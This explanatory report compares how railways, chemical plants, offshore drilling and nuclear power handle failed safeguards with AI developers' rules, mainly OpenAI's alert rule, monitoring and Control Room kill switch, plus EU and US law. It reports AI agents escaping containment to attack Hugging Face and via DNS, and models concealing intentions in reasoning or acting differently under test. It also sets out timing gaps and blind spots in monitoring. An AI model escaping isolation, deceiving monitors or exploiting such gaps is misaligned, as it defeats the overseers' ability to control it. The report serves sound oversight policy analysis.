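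As soon as is safe and practicable, the crew must report the failure to a designated officer of the railway that controls the track. If the fault is in the train's own equipment, the train may go no farther than the next designated repair point ahead. This rule limits how far the train may run with the fault but sets no time limit. On lines where the failed system was the only way of sending the crew binding instructions, the railway must clear other traffic from the track ahead. Until it has done so, the train may not exceed *restricted speed*, which is slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see and never above 20 mph.

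Lower speed is a good compensating measure because its effect is easy to predict. A train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 20 mph it has about a ninth of the energy it has at 59 mph, and the driver has longer to react. Slowing AI agents down also gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't reduce the harm a single action can cause. To limit that harm, a developer would need something closer to the railway's separate limit for poisonous cargo. For example, agents that can change live systems could face tighter limits than agents working on a test copy.

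### Before departure and after it

A train may continue if its safety system fails along the way, but it generally may not leave the terminal if the system will not start. Until the end of 2022, a temporary exception let trains run under speed limits when the system would not start, potentially indefinitely. Since the exception expired, a failed server in a railway's back office can prevent every train that has not yet departed from leaving. The Federal Railroad Administration counted eight system-wide outages in 2023. Failures outside the trains' own equipment stopped the system from starting on about 236 passenger and 894 freight trains that year.

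In October 2024 the agency proposed a two-stage compromise. After a failure affecting several trains, they could run for 24 hours under the same limits as trains that lose protection on the way. After that they could not exceed restricted speed, which is at most 20 mph. The allowance would not apply to a single train with faulty equipment on board. Two commuter railways reported that their recent outages had lasted about two hours, so the first stage would probably cover most failures, and it would get commuters home when the system fails at midday. Rail unions worried that the allowance might degrade safety or delay repairs. The agency's answer was the second stage, since the lower speed would give railways a strong reason to fix their servers.

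This seems a better design than a long allowance at constant terms, because continued operation gets more expensive the longer the outage lasts. The proposal would also save the industry money, and the agency estimated net benefits of $81.8 million over ten years. However, the version of the regulations dated 8 July 2026 still contained the expired exceptions in the paragraph that the proposal would replace.

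When no standing rule covers an outage, railways have to ask the regulator for permission to keep running. On 5 December 2025, two companies that run trains in Florida, Brightline and Florida East Coast Railway, lost the servers that supported their train control system. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida’s and Florida East Coast Railway’s Requests to Operate* (2025) records that both applied for permission to continue and received it the same day. They could run without the system until 11:59 p.m. on 8 December, under speed limits and other restrictions. The agency invited public comments until 19 December, eleven days after the permission expired. The arrangement depended on an official who could decide within hours, and no AI developer has a regulator with that role.

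Railways also switch train control off on purpose, to replace a server or install new signals, and they need federal approval first. The agency normally has 45 days to decide. Under the 2024 proposal, the railway would have to show that the outage is technically necessary, falls at the least risky time and lasts no longer than the work requires. It would also have to explain how it will prevent each kind of accident that the system normally prevents. The agency prefers that railways do the work when no trains are running, as some already do.

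### Bypassing a safety function in a process plant

Chemical plants have automatic functions that act when something goes wrong. In a common example, a controller closes a tank's inlet valve when a sensor detects that the tank is nearly full. To test the sensor without closing the valve, a technician has to *bypass* the function (prevent it from acting). The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, allows a plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The plant may also keep running while a failed device is repaired, but it must go to a safe state if the repair exceeds a maximum permitted time. By contrast, no standard for factory machines described degraded operation when ZVEI published its scheme, so the scheme goes beyond existing rules.

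Engineers can calculate what a bypass costs. Suppose the tank's safety function suffers a hidden, dangerous failure on average once in 100 years, and the plant tests it once a year. A failure that occurs between tests stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the function is dead when it is needed is about

0.01 per year × 0.5 years = 0.005.

That falls within the band from 0.001 to 0.01 that the standard calls safety integrity level 2. Now suppose that technicians bypass the function for three days a year. It then cannot act for 0.8% of the year, which adds more to its average chance of failure than a year of ordinary wear does. The average rises to about 0.013, which is too high for level 2.

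The plant could reduce the risk with a compensating measure, such as stationing a worker at the tank with a separate level gauge and a hand valve. If that worker would fail to act in one emergency out of ten, the three days add only 0.0008, and the average stays below 0.006. But the measure has to be available for all three days, and the worker has to have time to reach the valve before the tank overflows.

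The yearly average also hides the much higher risk during the three days. If nobody stands in for the bypassed function, it is certain to fail when needed, which is 200 times its normal probability of failure. Even with the worker there, the risk is 20 times normal. Plants therefore need to limit the risk at any one moment as well as the total, as nuclear operators do. ZVEI also advises against extending a deadline to whatever such calculations permit, for much the same reason that nuclear plants have a fixed 30-day limit.

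### Drilling that has to stop at once

An offshore well can push oil and gas up the pipe with little warning. The *blowout preventer*, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, can seal it. On a subsea well, the crew controls the preventer through two underwater units called pods. If a control station or pod does not function properly, US federal regulations (30 CFR 250.738) require the operator to suspend further operations until it works again.

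So the crew has to stop drilling immediately, even though the other pod may still be able to close the valves. Nuclear operators with one of two emergency diesel generators out of service can keep running the reactor for 72 hours. The rules probably differ because drilling keeps creating the danger that the blowout preventer guards against, while running a reactor for three more days doesn't make a grid failure more likely. AI agents working on live systems seem more like drilling, because each new task is another chance for something to go wrong.

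The pressure in the rock remains after drilling stops, so the operator must put the well into a safe, controlled condition, for example by setting a cement plug, before taking the blowout preventer apart for repair. If a company has fitted more well-control components than the rules require and one of the extras fails a test, an independent third party must confirm that the preventer is still fit for use, and the regulator must accept its report before operations resume. This guards against a fault in the extra part that also affects the required ones, though it might discourage companies from fitting extras.

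### Bhopal

The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India shows what can happen when safeguards go out of service for separate reasons and nobody assesses the combined effect. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The tank overheated and released its contents over the city, killing thousands of people.

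The plant belonged to Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and had several protections against such a release. A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the liquid cold to slow any reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. The flare that should have burned off the remaining gas was disconnected because part of its pipework was awaiting replacement. The water sprays could not reach high enough to knock down the gas.

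Union Carbide has maintained that an employee let the water in deliberately, while others have blamed the washing of nearby pipes. The cause matters for deciding who was guilty, but it matters less here because the safeguards were meant to limit the damage however the reaction began. They might not have been enough even in working order, because engineers had designed the scrubber for a much smaller flow of gas. Refrigeration would probably have helped most, by giving the staff more time.

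Production of the chemical had stopped some weeks before. With no new liquid coming in, each safeguard may have looked less necessary, but the liquid already in the tank would have remained dangerous until somebody emptied it. Perez uses the process plant as his model of a sequenced shutdown, one that has to proceed in steps, and at Bhopal the most important step, emptying the tank, had not been taken. A rule that counted lapses together would have forced the plant's operators to decide what to do with those 40 tonnes. The minimum equipment list has a milder form of the same gap, because its advice on multiple faults is loose.

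### What these industries have in common

Pilots and shift supervisors, like reactor operators, work under rules that engineers or regulators set before the equipment failed. The rules also depend on what still works. A train can travel faster if the block signals still work, and a plant may keep running if a worker can do the failed valve's job.

These industries also record how often their equipment breaks. Railways report train control failures to the government every quarter, and process engineers assign a failure rate to each sensor and valve. These figures alone seldom determine the deadline. Three, ten and 120 days are round numbers that cover very different items, and the proposed 24 hours for trains is based more on daily timetables than on a calculation. The records do, however, give reason to believe that a second failure is unlikely before the deadline.

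Outsiders check most of this work. An FAA inspector approves each airline's list, and the railway regulator publishes requests to switch off train control. Process plants have weaker checks. IEC 61511 requires an assessment by at least one senior person from outside the design team, but that person may work for the same company. But an approved list did not prevent the Spanair crash, and inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the boric acid but did not understand what it meant.

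The table sets these rules beside the nuclear ones, including the limiting conditions for operation that a reactor must meet.

| | Aviation | Railways | Process plants | Offshore drilling | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Crew or mechanic, in the aircraft's log | Train crew, to a railway officer | Plant staff | Drilling operator | Plant operators |
| Voluntary entry | Not the purpose; a deferral postpones a repair | For repairs and upgrades, with prior federal approval | For tests and repairs, after a hazard analysis | For repairs, once the well is safe | For tests, maintenance and repairs, but not for convenience |
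| Time limit | 3, 10 or 120 days, or as listed for the item | Next repair point if the fault is on board; otherwise repair "without undue delay" | Maximum repair time for the function | None allowed for a faulty control station or pod | From none to 30 days in most cases |
| Compensating measures | Maintenance and operating procedures, flight restrictions | Lower speed, clear track ahead | Workers or other devices that stand in | A plug or other barrier before repairs | Checks on the remaining equipment and protection from other work |
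| Forced stop | No take-off with an unlisted fault or after the deadline | No departure if the system will not start | When the repair time runs out or risk reduction is inadequate | At once | After a missed deadline or a breach of a safety limit |
| Restart | Repair and a signed record | Working train control | Repair, test and removal of the bypass | Working equipment; regulator's approval in some cases | Limiting condition met; NRC approval after a safety-limit breach |

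## What do AI developers' own rules say when a safeguard fails?

AI developers mostly write their own safety rules, and most of the published ones cover whether a company may release a newly capable model before its safeguards are ready. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's rules for research systems have also included a 30-minute deadline for staff and an automatic stop when one particular safeguard goes down. These rules still don't make clear what an engineer should do when a monitor crashes.

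### What the published frameworks promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy, a document that sets out how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what protections it will add. In METR's comparison of the policies, nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight state conditions for halting development. The companies with both include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. xAI has conditions for deployment only, and Cohere has neither.

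As METR defines them, both kinds of halt occur when a dangerous capability emerges before the company can put the appropriate protections in place. Meta, for instance, commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Applying this commitment to a lapsed safeguard would be a stretch. A model above the threshold poses an unmitigated risk while its filter is broken, but this hardly counts as a risk the company cannot mitigate if the filter will be restored the same day. An engineer also couldn't tell from Meta's wording whether to stop the agents within a minute or a month.

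None of METR's nine elements concerns a safeguard that later fails. The closest is the timing of evaluations, which nine policies specify. These evaluations typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment, and they measure what the model can do rather than whether its safeguards still work.

A capability threshold can still stop work that is already under way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model in development. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing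 cyber capabilities* (2026). The new controls OpenAI listed included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. The trigger for this forced stop was again the model's growing ability, not a safeguard failure.

Under the same framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process suits decisions that can take weeks. It also lets the leaders who run the business overrule the group that assesses the risk, whereas the owner of a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit cannot alone decide to restart it.

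A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has an incident response plan that standardises triage, investigation and external reporting. Responders assess the cause and scope of an incident and take containment actions. A crashed monitor might well qualify as an incident, but on this description the responders decide whether the agents keep running in the meantime.

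### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a rule that gives staff a deadline in minutes. Its monitoring had until then concentrated on internal deployments and on frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning (RL), which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The new rule requires monitoring for:

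- all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model;
- all use of Astra with tools, whatever the purpose, a requirement that OpenAI added after its finding of 7 August.

The procedure, as OpenAI described it in August, runs as follows.

1. Activation classifiers, which are detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, run on every token (roughly, every word fragment) that the model produces.
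2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system has surfaced the activity.
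4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The best thing about the rule is that its last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. At OpenAI, a run should stop if doubt remains unresolved for half an hour, whereas at Davis-Besse the regulator in effect demanded proof of danger before it would close the plant, and the argument lasted months.

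How binding this is depends on the wording. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that call for an immediate pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own, softer wording, that the teams "are expected to" pause. That wording leaves some room for exceptions, but OpenAI didn't say who could excuse a team from pausing or what the teams must show before they resume a paused run.

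The two half-hours also don't begin when the agent misbehaves. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as it stood at the end of October. Frontier RL runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now skip the activation classifiers and go straight to a reviewer model. The reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. Since a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If an agent escapes just after one check and every later step takes its full allowance, the pause comes after

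30 minutes to the next check + 30 to the alert + 30 to the decision = 90 minutes.

That would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face attack, where the agents took more than a day to go from escape to breach, but an agent can delete a database in a few seconds.

The September DNS escape tested the rule a month after OpenAI published it. The alert came on time, within 15 minutes according to Business Today, but the run continued for more than two hours, probably because the monitor gave the event a low grade. The duty to pause within 30 minutes applies to highest-priority alerts, so it presumably never took effect. Railways avoid this weakness because train crews don't have to judge how serious a train control failure is before slowing down.

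### The cost of monitoring, and its blind spots

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output (inference compute), though the figure varies a good deal between training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes the increase to wider coverage, since the company had previously monitored only the highest-risk runs. A second monitor running alongside the first, ready to take over if it failed, would presumably add about as much again, bringing the total to 40%. A company might reasonably prefer to stop its agents for an hour now and then, but it would need a rule requiring them to stop.

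A monitor can also become less reliable while its running costs stay the same. OpenAI's investigators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reflect a model's actual motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. OpenAI uses the word *monitorability* for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it measures this during training and before deployment. A large enough drop in monitorability would be a lapse by the airlines' standard for broken equipment.

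Some of OpenAI's checks could reveal a monitor that has failed silently. Where the activation classifiers are in use, the company sends a random 5% of the activity they have cleared for further review, NDTV Profit reports. If the classifiers missed 14 separate pieces of bad behaviour, and the sampling picked each one independently, the chance that at least one would get a second look is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

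So a single miss will probably go unnoticed, but reviewers should notice fairly soon if a classifier has stopped working, provided they recognise what they see. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the system. These resemble the monthly diesel test at a nuclear plant, but a failed test there starts the repair clock, and under the August rule it has no such consequence.

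The larger omission is that OpenAI's August post doesn't cover a monitor crash, as in the noon case. Nothing would raise an alert, so the 30 minutes would never begin. A strict manager could argue that the run must stop because OpenAI requires monitoring, while a more relaxed one could let the agents finish their tasks as a colleague reads along. The post would not settle the disagreement. In nuclear terms, OpenAI has written the limiting condition for operation but not the action to take when it isn't met. It also has no equivalent of the default shutdown in LCO 3.0.3.

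### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases has a more ambitious plan for stopping runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines built on alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include a live monitoring system that should miss as little as possible, and a priority alert that contacts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run before it causes harm. This would remove the half-hour the August rule allows for human judgement.

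The guidelines also ask developers to track whether their models recognise that they are being tested, and to set specific blocking thresholds. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and a safety case based on that evidence no longer describes the model accurately. A threshold for this would serve the same purpose as the nuclear limit on how far a reactor core may drift from its predicted behaviour. The Indian Express gives no figure for the threshold and no deadline for re-examining the evidence.

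OpenAI also recommends that developers store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards, for example in accounts that allow data to be written only once. This would help with restarting after a lapse, because an investigator could read what the agents did without worrying that an agent or a colleague had edited the record.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and limits the guidelines to RL training, which excludes both internal and external deployment. It explains the modest wording by saying that each new level of capability brings emergent complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That is a fair reason for modesty in arguing that a model is safe, but a weaker excuse for having no operating rules. A developer can decide in advance what to do when a monitor crashes without a theory of emergent behaviour, much as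 airlines use round-number deadlines for equipment failures.

The blogger thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing the proposal would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice, but was unsure it would be enough. Part of the proposal has since become mandatory. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every OpenAI research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case.

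### A stop that does not wait for staff

That requirement came with a system that OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced in November 2026. The system, also called Control Room, tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research infrastructure and can cut them off. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code gets an identity number from Control Room. The job sends that number with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system marks it as terminated in Control Room, and the engine then rejects all its further requests.

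The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the instruction. Raj attributes the delay to a cache that stores recent permissions so that the system can handle the volume of requests. OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes constantly, which makes it a poor place for a critical protection. This design also helps if an agent tampers with its own job's code, because the agent still needs permission.

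Control Room also has a rule for its own failure. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that if a fault or an attacker takes the service down, the engines deny every request until it is working again. This rule already applied to frontier research when the system launched, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days. For this one component, OpenAI has in effect adopted the offshore drillers' rule, a mandatory shutdown with a defined trigger and no grace period that needs no one's approval.

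Raj and The Insider describe this response only for an outage of Control Room and mention no response to an outage of the monitor. OpenAI seems to have the systems needed for one already. Control Room could refuse permission to any job whose monitor had not reported within the past minute, which would resolve the noon case without relying on anyone's courage. False alarms and brief network faults would then interrupt research, and staff would be tempted to ask for exceptions, so OpenAI would need to know how often monitors drop out before choosing the interval.

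Stopping the model's output may not leave the system in a safe state. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may continue after Control Room has withdrawn its permission, though it gets nothing more from the model. A script that an agent launched a minute earlier could presumably run to its end, and the agent could no longer clean up afterwards. This may do little harm in a sealed test environment, but with live systems it brings back the problem of the old file being deleted and the new one not yet written.

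CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system, or figures on how often it has terminated jobs and how many of those terminations followed false alerts. Control Room also doesn't cover the models that customers use. Raj reports that OpenAI's external service is more centralised and already has its own way to take a model down. So a software company whose coding agents run on OpenAI's models would have to arrange its own way to stop them.

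### Protection in layers, with a review at each stage

In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI indicates that it thinks it can tolerate some failures because it arranges its protections in four layers. If one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit the damage or raise an alert. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment among OpenAI's employees, and another to move to external deployment. At each of these three stages, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may review those judgements, under the oversight of the board's committee.

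During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

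The same lapse therefore has different consequences at different stages. If a monitor fails during training, the model is still in a sealed environment. If it fails while employees are using the model on real code, much of that isolation is already gone, and the company is relying heavily on the model's good behaviour. Time limits on running without a safeguard could be shorter when fewer other protections remain, just as the nuclear limits are shorter when fewer power sources remain. OpenAI's stage reviews won't produce such limits by themselves, because they take place when a model is about to advance to the next stage, not when a monitor fails.

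One of OpenAI's design standards is close to the nuclear assumption that a plant must survive the worst single failure. OpenAI states in its August post that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service should give access to the internet or to other internal networks. After a first failure at a reactor, the operator has a limited time to repair it, but OpenAI's standard sets no deadline. A compromised service could stay unrepaired for weeks, and the network would still meet the standard on paper until a second one failed.

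This reasoning also requires the layers to fail independently. In July they did not, because the agents escaped by exploiting weaknesses in research infrastructure that many workloads shared. OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. In September the isolation failed, but the monitor kept working and caught the escape, which is how layers should behave. That is encouraging, though it is one case, and the company still halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

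### Who may decide to carry on

OpenAI's safeguards differ in who can override a stop. The session monitor it added for its long-running model can pause the work if the model seems to be getting round a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false, so the person who wants the task finished also judges the alarm. An airline would not let the captain of a delayed flight approve an extension to a repair deadline. For a highest-priority alert in research, however, OpenAI calls in three teams, at least two of which have no obvious stake in finishing the run.

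There is a case for the lighter arrangement, because the user knows the task and can often see at once that they requested a command that looks suspicious. If every false alarm needed a security team, people would soon turn the monitor off. A compromise might let the user dismiss minor alarms but have someone else handle any that involve access to new systems.

### Other developers' rules

Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR compared, has thresholds for misalignment as well as for misuse and automated machine-learning research. xAI's framework lists loss of control as one of its two main risk categories. Both companies recognise the kind of danger that monitoring running agents is supposed to catch. But METR quotes xAI as outlining thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which commits the company to little.

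Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR's comparison. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic's position was that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. This is a prediction about how well the guardrails work, and an operating rule has to cover cases where they fail. The article also mentions a string of recent cyber incidents that every major AI lab had reported.

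In the table, "not addressed" means the rule omits the point. "Not checked" means METR's comparison or the published accounts do not settle the point, so the company's full rules may cover it. The entries for the last four companies describe their policies as of December 2025.

| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Compensating measures | Forced stop | Restart conditions | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
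| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Model reaches the High or Critical threshold without sufficient safeguards | Not checked | Not checked | No deployment; at Critical, development also needs safeguards | Sufficient safeguards | Leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendation |
| OpenAI, August alert rule | Likely violation of a critical security boundary | 30 minutes to show that the alert is false | Not addressed | Staff "are expected to" pause | Not addressed | The three teams may dismiss a false alert; otherwise not addressed |
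| OpenAI, session monitor for long tasks | Signs that the model is bypassing a restriction | Not checked | Not checked | Monitor can pause the session | User examines the session | The user, if the alarm was false |
| OpenAI, Control Room | Control Room itself is unavailable | None allowed | None; model output stops | Automatic | Service restored | Not checked |
| Anthropic | Dangerous capability arrives before its safeguards | Not checked | Not checked | Halt to deployment and development | Not checked | Not checked |
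| Google DeepMind | Same | Not checked | Not checked | Halt to deployment and development | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Same; development stops at the critical threshold if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Not checked | Not checked | Halt to deployment and development | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Same | Not checked | Not checked | Halt to deployment | Not checked | Not checked |

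OpenAI's newest proposal is again based on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common standards requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. A working monitor would then at least be one of the conditions for continuing.

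The limits would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The OpenAI proposal does not specify who would enforce its limits or what role governments would have. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could write rules for lapses as well as for new capabilities.

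## What do laws and government guidance require?

Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law that limits how long an AI system may run after one of its safeguards has failed. The EU's AI Act contains binding duties to correct, suspend or withdraw AI systems, but most won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The closest government text to such a rule is a set of voluntary US practices from October 2026.

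### The EU's duties to stop

Most of the AI Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some systems count as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or running critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review.

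| Article | Whom it binds | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider (whoever puts the system on the market) | The person overseeing the system must be able to stop it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| 15 | Provider | The system must withstand faults; backup or fail-safe plans are one way | Same |
| 20 | Provider | A system that breaks the Act's rules must be corrected, withdrawn, disabled or recalled | Same |
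| 26 | Deployer | Use must stop if the system may present a risk | Same |
| 93 | Developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission may request safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |

Suppose a recruitment agency uses an AI system to rank applicants. A second program checks the rankings for discrimination and sends doubtful cases to a person. In 2028, the second program crashes.

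Under Article 14, the provider must have given the agency's staff a way to interrupt the ranking and halt it in a safe state, but the article does not specify when they must do so. Article 15 is looser because it lets the provider choose how to make the system robust. A spare checking program on another server would be a good fail-safe plan, but it is not required.

Article 26 comes closer to a mandatory shutdown. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Discrimination against applicants would count. But this duty depends on the agency's view of the risk, and the crash is only one piece of evidence about the risk. A manager who saw nothing wrong with the morning's rankings could in good faith expect the afternoon's to be fine too.

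The same article also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and this may matter more. If the instructions require the checking program to run whenever the system does, the agency breaks the rules by running the system without it, however low it judges the risk. A careful provider could write instructions much like a reactor's operating limits, with a time limit and compensating measures for each lapse, but the Act doesn't require this.

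Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to act immediately once it has reason to think that its system no longer conforms to the Act. The provider may choose to correct the system rather than disable it, so this duty isn't necessarily stricter than the 72 hours a nuclear plant gets for a broken diesel generator. The article doesn't settle whether agencies may keep using the system to rank applicants while the provider corrects it.

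None of this would normally apply to the coding agents in the noon case, because writing software isn't a listed use. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, which is when many of the failures in 2026 happened.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that such agents run on. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale harms to the public. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request that a developer comply with its duties, add safeguards where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever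 is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make the promises the developer offers there legally binding. This process suits a dispute over a model's general safety, but it doesn't help an engineer who must decide immediately whether to shut a system down, because no duty to stop arises until the Commission has looked into the matter and acted.

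The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties on systemic risk. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to develop, release or use a model, or continue doing so, only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must bring them to an acceptable level before proceeding. It may need to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or add safeguards, and it must then reassess the risks.

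The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, the possibility that someone will bypass, disable or subvert a safeguard. This resembles the reserve that ZVEI requires of factory machines before they may run degraded. A signatory with a large margin could argue that the risk remains acceptable during an hour without its monitor, so its agents may continue, but one with a small margin has promised to stop. The Code sets no figure for the margin and leaves the judgement to the signatory, so two companies with identical crashes could reach opposite conclusions and both claim to comply.

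The Code's deadlines are for reporting harm. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines do not apply when a monitor fails without causing any such harm.

### American law

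Perez concludes that the United States has no federal regime for stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but doesn't specify who may halt a deployment. It also disclaims any mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. When the government wanted to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that month, it used export controls instead.

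Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It had not become law by early October, when Perez completed his survey. He objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it suggests that the problem is building a reliable button. He thinks it is harder to decide who may press it, on what evidence, and who is accountable for a stop that is late or mistaken.

A stop button can fail to prevent harm because nobody presses it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Using that button took no special knowledge or permission, but an AI operator's staff will usually need one or both to shut down a system.

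Perez finds that state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report that an agent disabled its monitor, but would not have to report that a faulty update did so.

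New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's ordinary one. However, reporting an incident does not by itself stop the system.

California came close to adopting a stronger rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models, but the governor vetoed it that September. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it largely concerned developers' ability to stop a model and did not specify when a crashed monitor would require them to do so.

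### Forty instruments, seven with a duty to stop

Perez's survey covers forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

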